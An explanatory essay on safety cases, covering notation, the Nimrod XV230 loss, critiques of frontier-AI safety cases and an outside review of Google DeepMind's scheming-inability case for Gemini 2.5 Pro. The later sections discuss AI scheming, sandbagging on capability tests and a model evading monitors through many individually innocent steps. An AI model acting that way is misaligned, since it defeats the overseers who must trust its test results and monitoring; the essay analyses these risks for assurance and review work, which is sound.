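# How AI safety cases are written for, and reviewed by, boards and auditors

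## What a safety case is and who reviews it

A safety case sets out the reasons and the evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear and chemical plants, railways and aircraft, usually before a major decision such as whether to build a system, license it or put it into service. The AI developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included safety cases in their policies for frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models.

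Safety cases originated in Britain, where the nuclear industry formally adopted them in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Until then, assurance in many industries had meant following design rules. A series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that following rules made companies examine the safety of their own systems closely. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a review in which reviewers start by assuming the system is unsafe and the developer has to persuade them otherwise. The conclusion must also be about an outcome. "We tested the system with the best techniques" may be true and useful, but it describes a process, and a system can go through an excellent process and still be dangerous.

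### The parts, in a small example

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a delivery van. A very short (and invented) safety case might run as follows.

- Top-level claim: the van is acceptably safe on paved roads with a load of up to 500 kg.
- Sub-claim 1: it stops within the required distance on wet and dry asphalt. Evidence: a report on 60 braking tests.
- Sub-claim 2: it stays upright in an emergency swerve. Evidence: a report on 40 swerve tests.
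- Assumption: drivers keep the load centred and under the limit.
- Defeater: the test drivers swerved an empty van, and a tall load makes a van easier to tip.
- Residual risk: a tyre can still burst at speed, and the head of engineering accepts this in writing.

The argument is the reasoning that connects these six lines: a van that stops in time and stays upright is safe enough on a road. The lines give no reason to trust the van on rough ground, such as a hillside track, so a manufacturer who wanted to sell it to hill farmers would need different tests and a new argument.

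The setting is harder to define for AI, because thousands of people may use one model for anything they like, and the model can become more capable after release as users find better prompts and build better software around it. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that allows for a year of such improvement, after which the developer has to write a new one.

An assumption is a statement deliberately left unproven in a safety case. For example, a safety case for a van might assume that drivers spread the load evenly. If they stack boxes along one side, the conclusion no longer follows, even though every test result is still correct.

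A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a safety case, and it matters which part of the case the doubt concerns. The usual terms, set out in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024), are rebutting, undermining and undercutting. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as news that a van of this model has tipped over on a motorway. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as the possibility that nobody calibrated the instruments. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even if the evidence is accurate. For example, the swerve report may be accurate, but it covers only an empty van. A reviewer who dismissed the report as unreliable would send the engineers to recalibrate their instruments when they should repeat the test with a full load.

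Authors can answer a defeater by changing the system, by changing the argument or by showing that the doubt was mistaken. The last is the easiest to abuse. *Defeater Cards* (2026) therefore proposes a written record of each defeater's severity and underlying assumptions, and the reason for including or dismissing it, so that a later reviewer can check the reasoning and reopen the question if circumstances change.

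Residual risk is the risk that remains after all this. In safety engineering, a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. In British practice, the risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the owner may stop reducing it only when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

Even when a safety case has no known defeaters, the reader must still judge how confident to be in its top-level claim. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to quantify that confidence for a seven-component fragment of an AI safety case. If the top-level claim needs all seven components, and the doubts about them are independent, then 95% confidence in the claim requires about 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). A real case has many more components. Barrett and colleagues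 doubted that anyone could reach such figures for components that involve judgements about the future, though they noted that several separate lines of argument for the same claim might ease the problem. They still found the exercise worthwhile because trying to estimate confidence exposes weak places in the case.

### Reading a diagram

Safety cases can run to hundreds of pages, so authors often draw the argument as a tree. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines the most common notation, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Rectangles contain claims, called "goals", and circles, called "solutions", point to evidence. A parallelogram between a claim and its sub-claims contains a "strategy", a sentence explaining how the sub-claims together support the claim. An oval marked with the letter A contains an assumption.

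In this notation, the van's top-level claim is a rectangle at the top of the page. A solid-headed arrow runs down from it to a parallelogram ("argue over each way the van could cause a crash"). Two more lead from there to rectangles for braking and stability, each with a circle underneath for its test report. A hollow-headed arrow links the assumption about loads to the top rectangle. The arrows run from a claim towards its support, and the standard forbids loops, so no claim can end up supporting itself.

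A hollow diamond under a rectangle means the authors have not yet developed that line of argument. A dashed arrow marks a challenge, and a cross over a box or an arrow means a challenge has succeeded. The doubt about the empty van would be a dashed arrow pointing at the line between "stays upright" and the swerve report, with the report left unmarked.

The other notation, Claims-Arguments-Evidence or CAE, has fewer parts. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a page by the firm that developed it, lists three: a claim is a statement that someone can judge true or false, an argument describes the approach to supporting it, and evidence is a reference to a report or other record. The argument can be omitted when the intended audience will find the approach obvious. Feakins and colleagues criticize one published framework for linking evidence directly to the claim that an AI system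 poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument in between. Their criticism holds even under Adelard's more relaxed rule, because hardly anyone would find it obvious how test results could rule out attacks that nobody has yet invented.

A tidy diagram proves very little. According to the Safety-Critical Systems Club, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) records what the author asserts, and using it does not make the assertion true.

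### How the idea reached AI

Two papers from 2024 brought the safety case into the debate about frontier AI, and most later work builds on them. In *Safety Cases*, published in March, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) proposed a way for a developer to justify the claim that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, meaning roughly thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The developer starts with the whole system it wants to deploy, including the models, the surrounding software and the people who monitor it. It lists the outcomes that must not happen, justifies its assumptions about the setting, and splits the system into subsystems. It then argues that no subsystem is likely to cause one of those outcomes alone, and finally that no combination of subsystems is likely to either.

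The paper's most lasting contribution was to classify the arguments a developer might use. In an *inability* argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. To test this claim, a red team (people whose job is to attack the system) works out how someone might do serious harm with the system and designs tasks that anyone following those plans would have to be able to do. The developer then trains the model specifically on these tasks. If the model still fails, the failure counts as evidence, provided that the training would have brought out the ability if it existed and that the red team was about as inventive as real attackers.

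In a *control* argument, developers accept that the system might be capable of harm and rely on the measures around it, such as monitoring or restricted internet access. In a *trustworthiness* argument, they also accept this, but claim that the system reliably behaves as intended. The weakness of this argument is that a model might behave well during tests and misbehave once it has a good opportunity. In a *deference* argument, they rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have earned trust. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to use these arguments in roughly this order as their systems grew more powerful, and thought that strong arguments for very powerful systems would need new research.

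In an October 2024 paper, Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, focused more on the decision that a safety case informs. They divided a case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, with the objectives defining "safe enough". In their example, a risk is unacceptable if the yearly probability of an event with at least 1,000 deaths reaches one in ten million. No one could measure the risk from an AI model that precisely, so they expected early cases to use proxies, especially capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. They advised decision-makers not to rely on safety cases until the methods were more robust, but urged developers to start writing them because practice was the most likely way to improve the methods.

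Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older safety-engineering tradition, think both papers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the practice. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and test flights without a crash are only one part of the argument for its safety. They say AI developers tend to start the safety case when the model is finished and to argue that testers found nothing alarming. This objection applies more to Clymer and colleagues, who deliberately covered only deployment decisions, than to Buhl and colleagues, who advise developers to sketch the case before training and keep updating it after release.

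### Four documents that people confuse

AI developers publish several kinds of safety document, and a model can have all of them at once.

| Document | What it covers | What a reader can learn from it | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | All of a developer's frontier models | Which risks the company tracks, and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold | The company's leadership, because the policy binds every team |
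| Safety case | One system in one setting | Why this system is safe enough for this decision | The authoring team for the argument, the risk owner for the residual risk |
| Risk report | The developer's models, at intervals | How large the developer thinks the risks from its models are | The developer, through whichever officer or body its policy names |
| System card | One model, at release | What the tests found and which safeguards are in place | The developer, in the company's name |

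Established industries have standards that spell out safety obligations, but Feakins and colleagues point out that frontier AI has nothing comparable. Each company therefore largely decides for itself who signs its safety case. A reviewer should find out early who signed and whether that person had the authority to say no.

Safety frameworks also go by different names. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, calls them "frontier safety policies" in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A company may also have two frameworks. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit Californian and European law, and kept its older Preparedness Framework as the basis of its approach to the most serious risks.

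The most serious mistake is to confuse following a framework with being safe. Suppose a system card reports that a model failed a test of weapons knowledge, and the framework permits the release of models that fail it. The developer has followed its own rule, but someone still has to explain why a model that fails this test cannot give serious help to a weapons maker. Buhl and colleagues assign that explanation to the safety case, which has to justify the framework's thresholds as well as record that the developer respected them.

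### The readers, and what each can decide

The people who write a safety case are its first critical readers. They choose the line of argument and the scope, and when the argument doesn't fully support the claim, they can narrow the claim or ask for another safeguard.

An internal safety committee then approves the case or sends it back. Its members check whether the sub-claims, if all true, would establish the top-level claim, and whether the evidence supports each sub-claim. Buhl and colleagues also want reviewers to reproduce some of the tests. They recommend that developers promise not to release future generations of models until a safety case has passed internal review. In a company that makes this promise, the committee nearly has a veto over those releases.

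Internal audit is a company function that is independent of the teams it checks. It decides what to examine and what to report to the board, but it does not approve models. For example, it might check and report whether the committee saw the full safety case, or whether the monitoring that the case relies on is running.

Outside reviewers may contribute a single piece of evidence, answer a narrow question in their own field, or assess the entire case. They decide their own verdict, but can block a release only if the company or the law has given them that power. Barrett and colleagues want outsiders whose explicit task is to find flaws, since developers have blind spots about their own systems. Clymer and colleagues would go further and have independent experts write an opposing "risk case". Feakins and colleagues reply that the risk case was originally meant to replace the safety case, and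 that the British Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea.

The board, or the senior managers it delegates to, can approve the training run or release, refuse it, or attach conditions. Many of these readers have little technical background, so Barrett and colleagues prefer to show them confidence levels in pictures where possible. The picture should come with the list of open defeaters, so that the board sees where the argument may fail as well as how it fits together.

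A regulator's powers depend on the law. In the nuclear, petrochemical and rail industries, a regulator must approve the safety case before it grants a licence. Buhl and colleagues describe weaker arrangements for AI, in which a regulator might receive safety cases but have no power to stop a release, or might use a safety case after an accident to judge whether the developer had been negligent.

Throughout this chain of reviewers, there is a trade-off between independence and expertise. A company's own safety team knows the model well but works for the people who want to release it, while an ethics board is freer to object but has less time and less hands-on knowledge. Buhl and colleagues conclude from experience in other industries that safety cases depend on a capable review body to catch errors and confirmation bias. One of their sources is Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 inquiry into the loss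 of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, an aircraft that had a safety case.

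## The Nimrod safety case, accepted with hazards still open

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 finished refuelling in mid-air over Afghanistan. Within 90 seconds the crew had two warnings, one of them for fire. Six minutes after the fire warning, the aircraft exploded at about 3,000 feet, killing all 14 people on board. The Secretary of State for Defence asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to find out why, and his report, *The Nimrod Review*, appeared in 2009. In a speech to the oil industry, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) explained that the crew never had a chance of controlling the fire, because it started in a part of the lower fuselage that they couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

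Fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling and touched a duct at about 400 degrees. Engineers had created this danger in stages, by fitting the duct in about 1969, adding to it in about 1979 and installing permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. BAE Systems, whose predecessor companies did that work, responded that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Some doubt is reasonable, since enemy forces in the area cut short the investigation at the crash site and most of the wreckage later disappeared. But the investigators had photographs and the aircraft's recording equipment, and British and American accident specialists supported their main findings. The doubt also matters less when judging how the people who wrote and reviewed the safety case handled a fire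 hazard they had already listed.

### Who wrote it, who advised and who signed

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case, and its customer, the Nimrod Integrated Project Team, carried out the third. The team was the Ministry of Defence office responsible for the fleet. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work ran from 2001 to 2005.

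According to the review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE handed over the work with 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Open hazards were ones that nobody had finished dealing with, and unclassified hazards had no risk category. The two groups overlapped, and hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot duct, was in both.

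At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the customer's project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had completed the task properly and that they could sign it off. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately withheld how many hazards remained open or unclassified. For many of those hazards, BAE had offered only a vague recommendation for further work.

The project team and QinetiQ could have found out about the open hazards themselves. The project team had BAE's reports but did not read them carefully. It had put a relatively junior person in charge of the project without adequate supervision. QinetiQ sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical meeting and later signed off BAE's work without having read any of the reports. Haddon-Cave criticized eight individuals over the safety case: three at BAE, three in the project team and two at QinetiQ.

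Haddon-Cave also blamed the ministry above them, where the defence logistics organisation was trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years. Safety was no longer the top priority, according to the chapter of his review reproduced in UKMAMS OBA's *XV230 Chapter 13*. A former senior officer told him that officers who wanted promotion once had to be on top of airworthiness, but by 2004 they had to be on top of their budgets.

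### How an open hazard became a tolerable one

Between the handover and the accident, the fire hazard's status changed from "Open" to "Tolerable", although the fuel and the hot duct were still in the same places.

1. The people involved assumed the answer. The Nimrod had flown for 30 years, so they thought it was safe anyway and treated the safety case as paperwork. The flying record was weaker evidence than it looked, because the aircraft were ageing, the RAF was using them more heavily, and people had grown used to fuel leaks.
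2. BAE's engineers listed the fire hazard but did not assess it properly. The entry in the hazard log (the running list of known hazards and what has been done about each) therefore recorded an unanswered question.
3. At the handover, BAE presented the task as complete. That is a claim about a contract, and it is easy to hear it as a claim about an aircraft.
4. The signatures then rested on one another. The project team relied on BAE and QinetiQ, and QinetiQ relied on BAE. Anyone counting signatures would have seen organisations agreeing, when only BAE had studied the hazards and BAE had not finished.
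5. The project team worked through the leftover hazards itself and put the fire hazard in the "Tolerable" category, on grounds that Haddon-Cave called manifestly inadequate.

After the fifth step, the hazard log no longer contradicted the conclusion. To notice a problem, a later reader would have had to ask why the category had changed.

Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, had described a similar trap in an article that Haddon-Cave endorsed. A safety case diagram can follow every rule of its notation and still contain the claim that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated, with a reference to a hazard log where the evidence is less straightforward.

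The people most likely to object to the safety case were the personnel at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's home base. In a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave said that they had no part in the work and that very few of them knew the safety case existed. It could be fully accessed from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site. In November 2004 a section of the same duct system ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a wake-up call. A safety case in daily use would have given someone a reason to reopen the fire hazard.

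Milder versions of the Nimrod faults are common, and Britain's nuclear inspectors meet them too. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) warns inspectors about unsupported assumptions that are treated as facts a few chapters later. It also describes companies that move unsolved problems into an action plan with no firm dates, and reviewers who approve many documents one at a time and assume that the whole is sound.

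### What Haddon-Cave wanted changed

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases. Most of his recommendations on them concern who writes them and how long they are:

- The regulator or the armed services should write and maintain them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and repair the aircraft.
- Each type of aircraft should have one concise document for its whole life, backed by one register of risks.
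- The documents should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite".
- Their name should change to "Risk Cases", to remind everyone that the purpose is to manage risk.
- The official definition should shrink to "reasonable confirmation" that risks are as low as reasonably practicable.

He complains about paperwork in all of these. He used "paper safety" to describe a culture in which people produced documents instead of thinking about the danger. Consultants wrote at great length, partly to justify their invoices and partly for what he called the "thud factor". Auditors checked how a safety case had been produced but not its substance. A former railway inspector had told an earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors chased paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

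Haddon-Cave mostly advised readers of safety cases to ask questions, such as "What if?", "Why?", "Can you show me?" and "Can you prove it?" He said that an organisation that hires others to do the work must not "outsource" its thinking. He also wanted less PowerPoint, because audiences watch the slides when they should be thinking. The project team had accepted the Nimrod safety case at a PowerPoint presentation. If anyone there had asked how many hazards were still open, BAE would have had to disclose the figure or lie about it.

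The government accepted almost all of the review's 84 recommendations, but *MASSC Issue 3*, a later British military manual, still calls the document an Air System Safety Case rather than using the new name. Under the manual, "acceptably safe" means that the senior officer who owns the risk confirms that every risk is as low as reasonably practicable and that the remaining risk is tolerable. An open hazard should fail that test, because nobody can confirm that a risk has been reduced far enough if nobody has assessed it. A hazard wrongly marked "Tolerable" could still pass.

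### Leveson's objection

The problem may be the format of safety cases. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is probably their best-known critic, according to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025). She objects to them because of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion one already holds and to read unclear evidence in its favour. An engineer asked to prove that an aircraft is safe will collect reasons to think so. If asked instead how the aircraft might kill its crew, the same engineer would look in different places and might read the same test results differently. A careful reviewer can only partly correct for this, because they mostly see the evidence the author chose to collect.

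The Nimrod case largely supports her. Haddon-Cave complained that safety cases tend to be self-fulfilling, because their authors argue that a platform is safe and don't examine what might make it unsafe. His remedy doesn't fully solve this, since an author who has to supply "reasonable confirmation" still knows which answer is wanted.

Advocates of safety cases reply that reviewers should search for defeaters and build the opposing argument, as outside reviewers have since tried with a Google DeepMind safety case. Kelly wrote that a safety case needs one person with the skill to develop it and another with the skill to challenge it, and that the second is too often missing. The Office for Nuclear Regulation tells its inspectors to assume that a plant is unsafe until someone has proved it safe.

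The advice to look for defeaters fits the Nimrod very well in one way. BAE's engineers had found the fatal hazard, and the safety case itself recorded a defeater by marking that hazard "Open". A reviewer could have challenged the case just by reading it patiently. But the project already had an independent adviser, who signed without reading it. Telling reviewers to look for defeaters does little good if they lack the time to look or don't want to find any.

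*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* draws a more hopeful lesson, that safety cases are crucial when people use them well. It cites Haddon-Cave's finding that a competent safety case would have saved the aircraft. The finding is plausible because the hazard was on the list. But it is a judgement about a hypothetical safety case, so it can't show how often real organisations write competent ones.

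### What frontier-AI safety cases lack by comparison

Feakins and colleagues worry that AI developers could produce the same "paper safety". Their paper, presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), compares published work on frontier-AI safety cases with established assurance practice. The problems they find are a missing argument between evidence and claim, a habit of starting the safety case only when the model is finished, and too little of the risk management that should come before the argument.

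In established practice, engineers first list the hazards. They remove the ones they can, reduce the rest, decide how much risk is acceptable and record these steps, often in a hazard log. The safety case then explains and defends the record. Feakins and colleagues illustrate the sequence with a model that might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The hazard comes from the training data, and the developer can't filter all of it out. So the developer trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. Because this works imperfectly, the developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. The risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, including a side effect of training on human feedback, which can make a model more inclined to flatter its users.

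OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported reducing a model's rate of scheming (secretly working against its developers' intentions) from over 10% to under 1%. In a safety case, the remaining fraction of a percent would be a residual risk that somebody would have to accept.

Feakins and colleagues also object to a proposal by Hilton and colleagues to write a separate safety case for each stage, such as pretraining (the first and largest stage of a model's training). The stages affect one another, and a reviewer who sees them separately can miss that. Hilton and colleagues also imply that arguments about an organisation's culture are relevant only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues suspect the opposite, and what happened with the Nimrod supports their view, since much of what went wrong was organisational.

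People usually justify trying safety cases in AI by pointing to their success in other dangerous industries. The broadest argument Feakins and colleagues make is that this justification no longer applies if AI developers leave out the techniques those industries rely on.

This criticism has limits. Feakins and colleagues are judging published papers and sketches, and a company's internal files may contain more. They accept that the writers of AI safety cases test rigorously and don't intend their cases as rubber stamps. Their own example shows how to structure an argument, but uses "X%" in place of most of the results. The Nimrod is also an awkward precedent for them, because its safety case came out of the tradition they recommend. It had listed hazards, risk categories and an independent adviser, and it still failed. Like the AI cases, though, it was started late, some 30 years after the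 aircraft entered service.

Keeping a hazard log does not ensure that anyone reads it. But Haddon-Cave could report the share of hazards still open, 40%, only because BAE's engineers had recorded each hazard individually. If an AI developer keeps no such list, a reviewer cannot count how many hazards remain open.

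## Google DeepMind's scheming safety case and its outside review

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, which describes a set of tests and uses the results to build a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the company's general-purpose models. The top-level claim is that the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. This is an inability argument in Clymer and colleagues' classification. Like BAE's engineers with the Nimrod, Phuong and colleagues also listed the problems they had not solved, as defeaters.

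Eleven months later, an outside team, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They set out to show that the safety case could not justify deploying the model. Their paper is separate from the one on confidence by Barrett, Fox and colleagues.

### The argument in logical form

As the reviewers reconstruct it, the argument turns on two abilities. Stealth is the ability to act without the people or programs on watch noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running, together with the ability to use that knowledge. Let H stand for "the model could cause severe harm by scheming", S for "it is as stealthy as the most skilled humans" and A for "it has basic situational awareness". Then:

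1. H → (S ∧ A). The model could cause severe harm only if it had both abilities.
2. ¬S ∨ ¬A. It lacks at least one of them.
3. Therefore ¬H. It could not cause severe harm.

The argument is valid, meaning the conclusion must be true if the premises are. A model needs both S and A to cause the harm, by the first premise, and the second premise is equivalent to ¬(S ∧ A), "it does not have both". Anyone who rejects the conclusion must therefore reject a premise, perhaps because a model could cause the harm without having both, or show that a word changed its meaning between lines.

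Phuong and colleagues supported the first premise mainly by comparing the model to an employee. They argued that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so an AI under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as those people. For the second premise, they used proxy tasks, or tests that stand in for real scheming, with five for stealth and eleven for situational awareness. By their measures, Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than humans on the stealth tasks and failed the situational awareness tasks.

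Because the second premise uses "or", it holds if either half is true. Suppose, for illustration, that a board member is 80% sure that the model lacks the stealth and 80% sure that it lacks the awareness. If the two judgments are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so she can be 96% sure that the model lacks at least one. But both judgments could be wrong for the same reason, such as the model sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests). If they were always wrong together, her confidence would stay at 80%. The Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) guidance that the reviewers followed discourages "or" arguments because readers often need both halves to be confident enough.

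### What Google DeepMind's framework asks for

The Frontier Safety Framework is Google DeepMind's standing policy on severe risks. Its first version appeared in May 2024. Version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, was still the newest on the company's list in late July.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a critical capability level as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along one of the main foreseeable routes, if nobody took precautions. It sets such levels for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks, for harmful manipulation and for automated machine-learning research. Version 3.1 added "tracked" capability levels for harm that is significant but less than severe. One of these now covers stealth and situational awareness.

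An alert threshold is set below a critical level as a warning. The company places it so that a model should cross it before there is any danger of the model reaching the critical level between assessments. When a model crosses the threshold, staff estimate how close it is to the critical level and write a response plan. The plan usually adds safeguards, but if staff judge that the critical level is still distant and the risk acceptable, they may just move the threshold.

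A model that reaches a critical level needs a safety case, which informs the assessment of residual risk. For automated research, the company has to find that risk acceptable before external release and before "high-risk" use by its own staff. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that version 3.0 had extended safety case reviews to large internal rollouts. Under the framework's general rules, a model at a tracked level needs a residual risk assessment but no safety case. The company may also accept the risk from a stealthy, situationally aware model if it judges the model very unlikely to be inclined to cause harm. The 2025 safety case argued only about ability, so it did not have to address inclination.

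Phuong and colleagues therefore wrote a safety case where the current framework would not require one. The framework treats the risk from a model that reaches no level as acceptable, because such a model should lack the abilities needed to do serious harm. This is an inability argument, and it works only if the levels are set correctly and the tests would have revealed the abilities. Buhl and colleagues wanted safety cases to justify both assumptions.

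Google DeepMind approves model releases internally, through its Launch Review forum (Google, 2026). ConductAtlas, a site that summarizes companies' policies, reports that an internal governance body must approve a safety case before broad deployment. A commentary on the latest version of the framework, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, praises the tracked levels but finds the new governance section thin and the accountability to outsiders limited. According to the framework, its risk assessments will often be partly subjective, which is a good reason to have someone else check them.

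### How the reviewers worked

The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in all. Between them they knew safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. They had little contact with Google DeepMind. Phuong clarified the intended top-level claim before they began, and the company had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

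The outside reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for writing and examining safety cases. Its standard is "indefeasible confidence", meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Reviewers who follow it check each step of the argument and record every defeater, or reason to doubt the argument, that they find. They also identify the general theories the argument relies on and check whether those theories hold in this setting.

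Each team member first read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts, so that members wouldn't influence one another. The team then examined the scope, built its own model of the system, worked out how the system might cause harm, checked the logic and weighed the evidence. Finally, it wrote opposing arguments.

### What the safety case covered

The scope check produced more gaps than answers.

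| Question | What the reviewers found | What they want developers to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Which decision does the document support? | Unclear. It may have supported a release or been exploratory research. | A statement of purpose |
| Which risks does it cover? | The text is about scheming, but the top-level claim covers any harm from a misaligned model. | A claim as narrow as the argument |
| What is severe harm? | No definition | A definition, with reasons |
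| What is the system? | Perhaps the model alone, perhaps the model with its tools, memory and safeguards | A description of the whole system |
| Where will it run? | "Internal deployment", which could mean Google DeepMind or all of Google | The teams, tasks, permissions and oversight |
| How long does the conclusion hold? | For "immediate successors" within four months | Conditions that end its validity |

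The reviewers had to define severe harm themselves before they could continue. They settled on losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident, after looking at New York's RAISE Act and British government security guidance. Google DeepMind researchers had written in another paper that society, rather than the company, should decide which harms count as severe. Barrett and colleagues replied that until society does so, the developer has to state what scale of harm its document covers. This seems right, because evidence that a model can't carry out sabotage costing $1 billion might be only weak evidence that it can't carry out sabotage costing $10 million, and a board needs to know which scale of risk it is accepting.

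The risk also depends heavily on what "internal" means. Google has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome, so a bad change there could reach billions of devices. The reviewers rated the deployment as highly critical because the possible harm was severe, many people might be exposed to it, and no one could be sure of stopping it once it began. In aviation or car manufacturing, a system with these risks would need formal hazard analysis, numerical risk targets and independent assessment.

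The period of validity raises a problem peculiar to AI, because the company wants to improve the same abilities that would invalidate the safety case. An assistant that understands its surroundings, plans ahead and can guess what people are thinking is more useful, but also better able to scheme. A four-month limit helps, but Barrett and colleagues also wanted measurable conditions that would end the safety case early if the model suddenly improved.

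### Whether severe harm needs stealth

To test the first premise, the reviewers looked for routes to severe harm that did not need both abilities. They divided these into "precursor" and "harm-materialisation" routes. On a precursor route, a model weakens the company's safety systems and a more capable successor later takes advantage. The first model could do this deliberately, or the systems could weaken because staff rely on AI so heavily that they no longer understand them. On a harm-materialisation route, a model causes the harm directly, either because it pursues its own aims or because an employee makes a mistake, such as giving it far more access than the task needs.

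In the reviewers' examples of employee mistakes, stealth and situational awareness would help the model cause harm but are not necessary. These examples defeat the broad top-level claim that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but not the narrower claim about scheming, because a model that does damage through someone's carelessness may not be hiding anything. The reviewers understood that Google DeepMind had chosen the broad wording on purpose, assuming that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. So the claim needs either narrower wording or much better evidence about oversight.

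The best-known part of the review is likely to be its two historical counter-examples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, ordinary controls failed and a single accepted change caused the damage, without anyone at the company needing exceptional stealth.

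These examples count against the safety case's claim that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. But Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, so only CrowdStrike meets their definition. Both events were also accidents, and Google DeepMind could answer that its premise concerns deliberate sabotage, which oversight might catch more often. That answer would be only partly convincing, since a saboteur could submit a change that looks like an honest mistake. The Société Générale case, in which a trader hid enormous bets from his bank, is a closer parallel to scheming, but the reviewers mention it only briefly.

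Their criticism of the supporting evidence is stronger. The safety case cites "threat modelling and examples" for the sentence about humans, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees. For situational awareness, it cites "expert consensus". One of the two sources on whether situational awareness is necessary, by Ngo and colleagues, also discusses ways an AI system can go wrong without it.

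A further objection is that S and A may not mean the same thing in both premises. A deployed model works inside software that gives it instructions, files, tools and sometimes a memory of earlier sessions. Barrett and colleagues argue that this software can supply some of the awareness a model lacks, and that many small steps, each innocent on its own, can add up to a harmful action that no monitor flags. The first premise is about what the whole deployed system could do, but the evidence for the second comes mainly from tests of the model itself. If S changes meaning between the premises, the argument is invalid.

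The amount of stealth a model needs also depends on how closely people watch it, and with no monitoring it would need none. An argument that appears to be about inability therefore contains a control argument. The reviewers noted this confusion at their first reading but didn't develop the point. It deserves more attention, because a company could make the conclusion false by cutting its monitoring budget, even if the model and the test results stayed the same.

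Barrett and colleagues recommend replacing the "or" in the second premise with "and". If either ability could be enough for severe harm, the first premise becomes H → (S ∨ A), and the developer must show that the model has neither ability (¬S ∧ ¬A), which is much harder. The revised argument still doesn't cover routes to severe harm that require neither ability, and the developer would have to rely on safeguards for those.

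### What the tests support

The reviewers used confirmation theory to judge the evidence for the second premise, comparing how likely the evidence is if the claim is true, P(E | C), with how likely it is if the claim is false, P(E | ¬C). Suppose that models without exceptional stealth fail a test 90% of the time and models with it fail 60% of the time, perhaps because they plan badly or fail on purpose. A failure is then only 1.5 times as likely if the model lacks exceptional stealth, so it is weak evidence that the model lacks it. Someone who was 80% confident of that before the test (odds of 4 to 1) should be about 86% confident after a failure (6 to 1).

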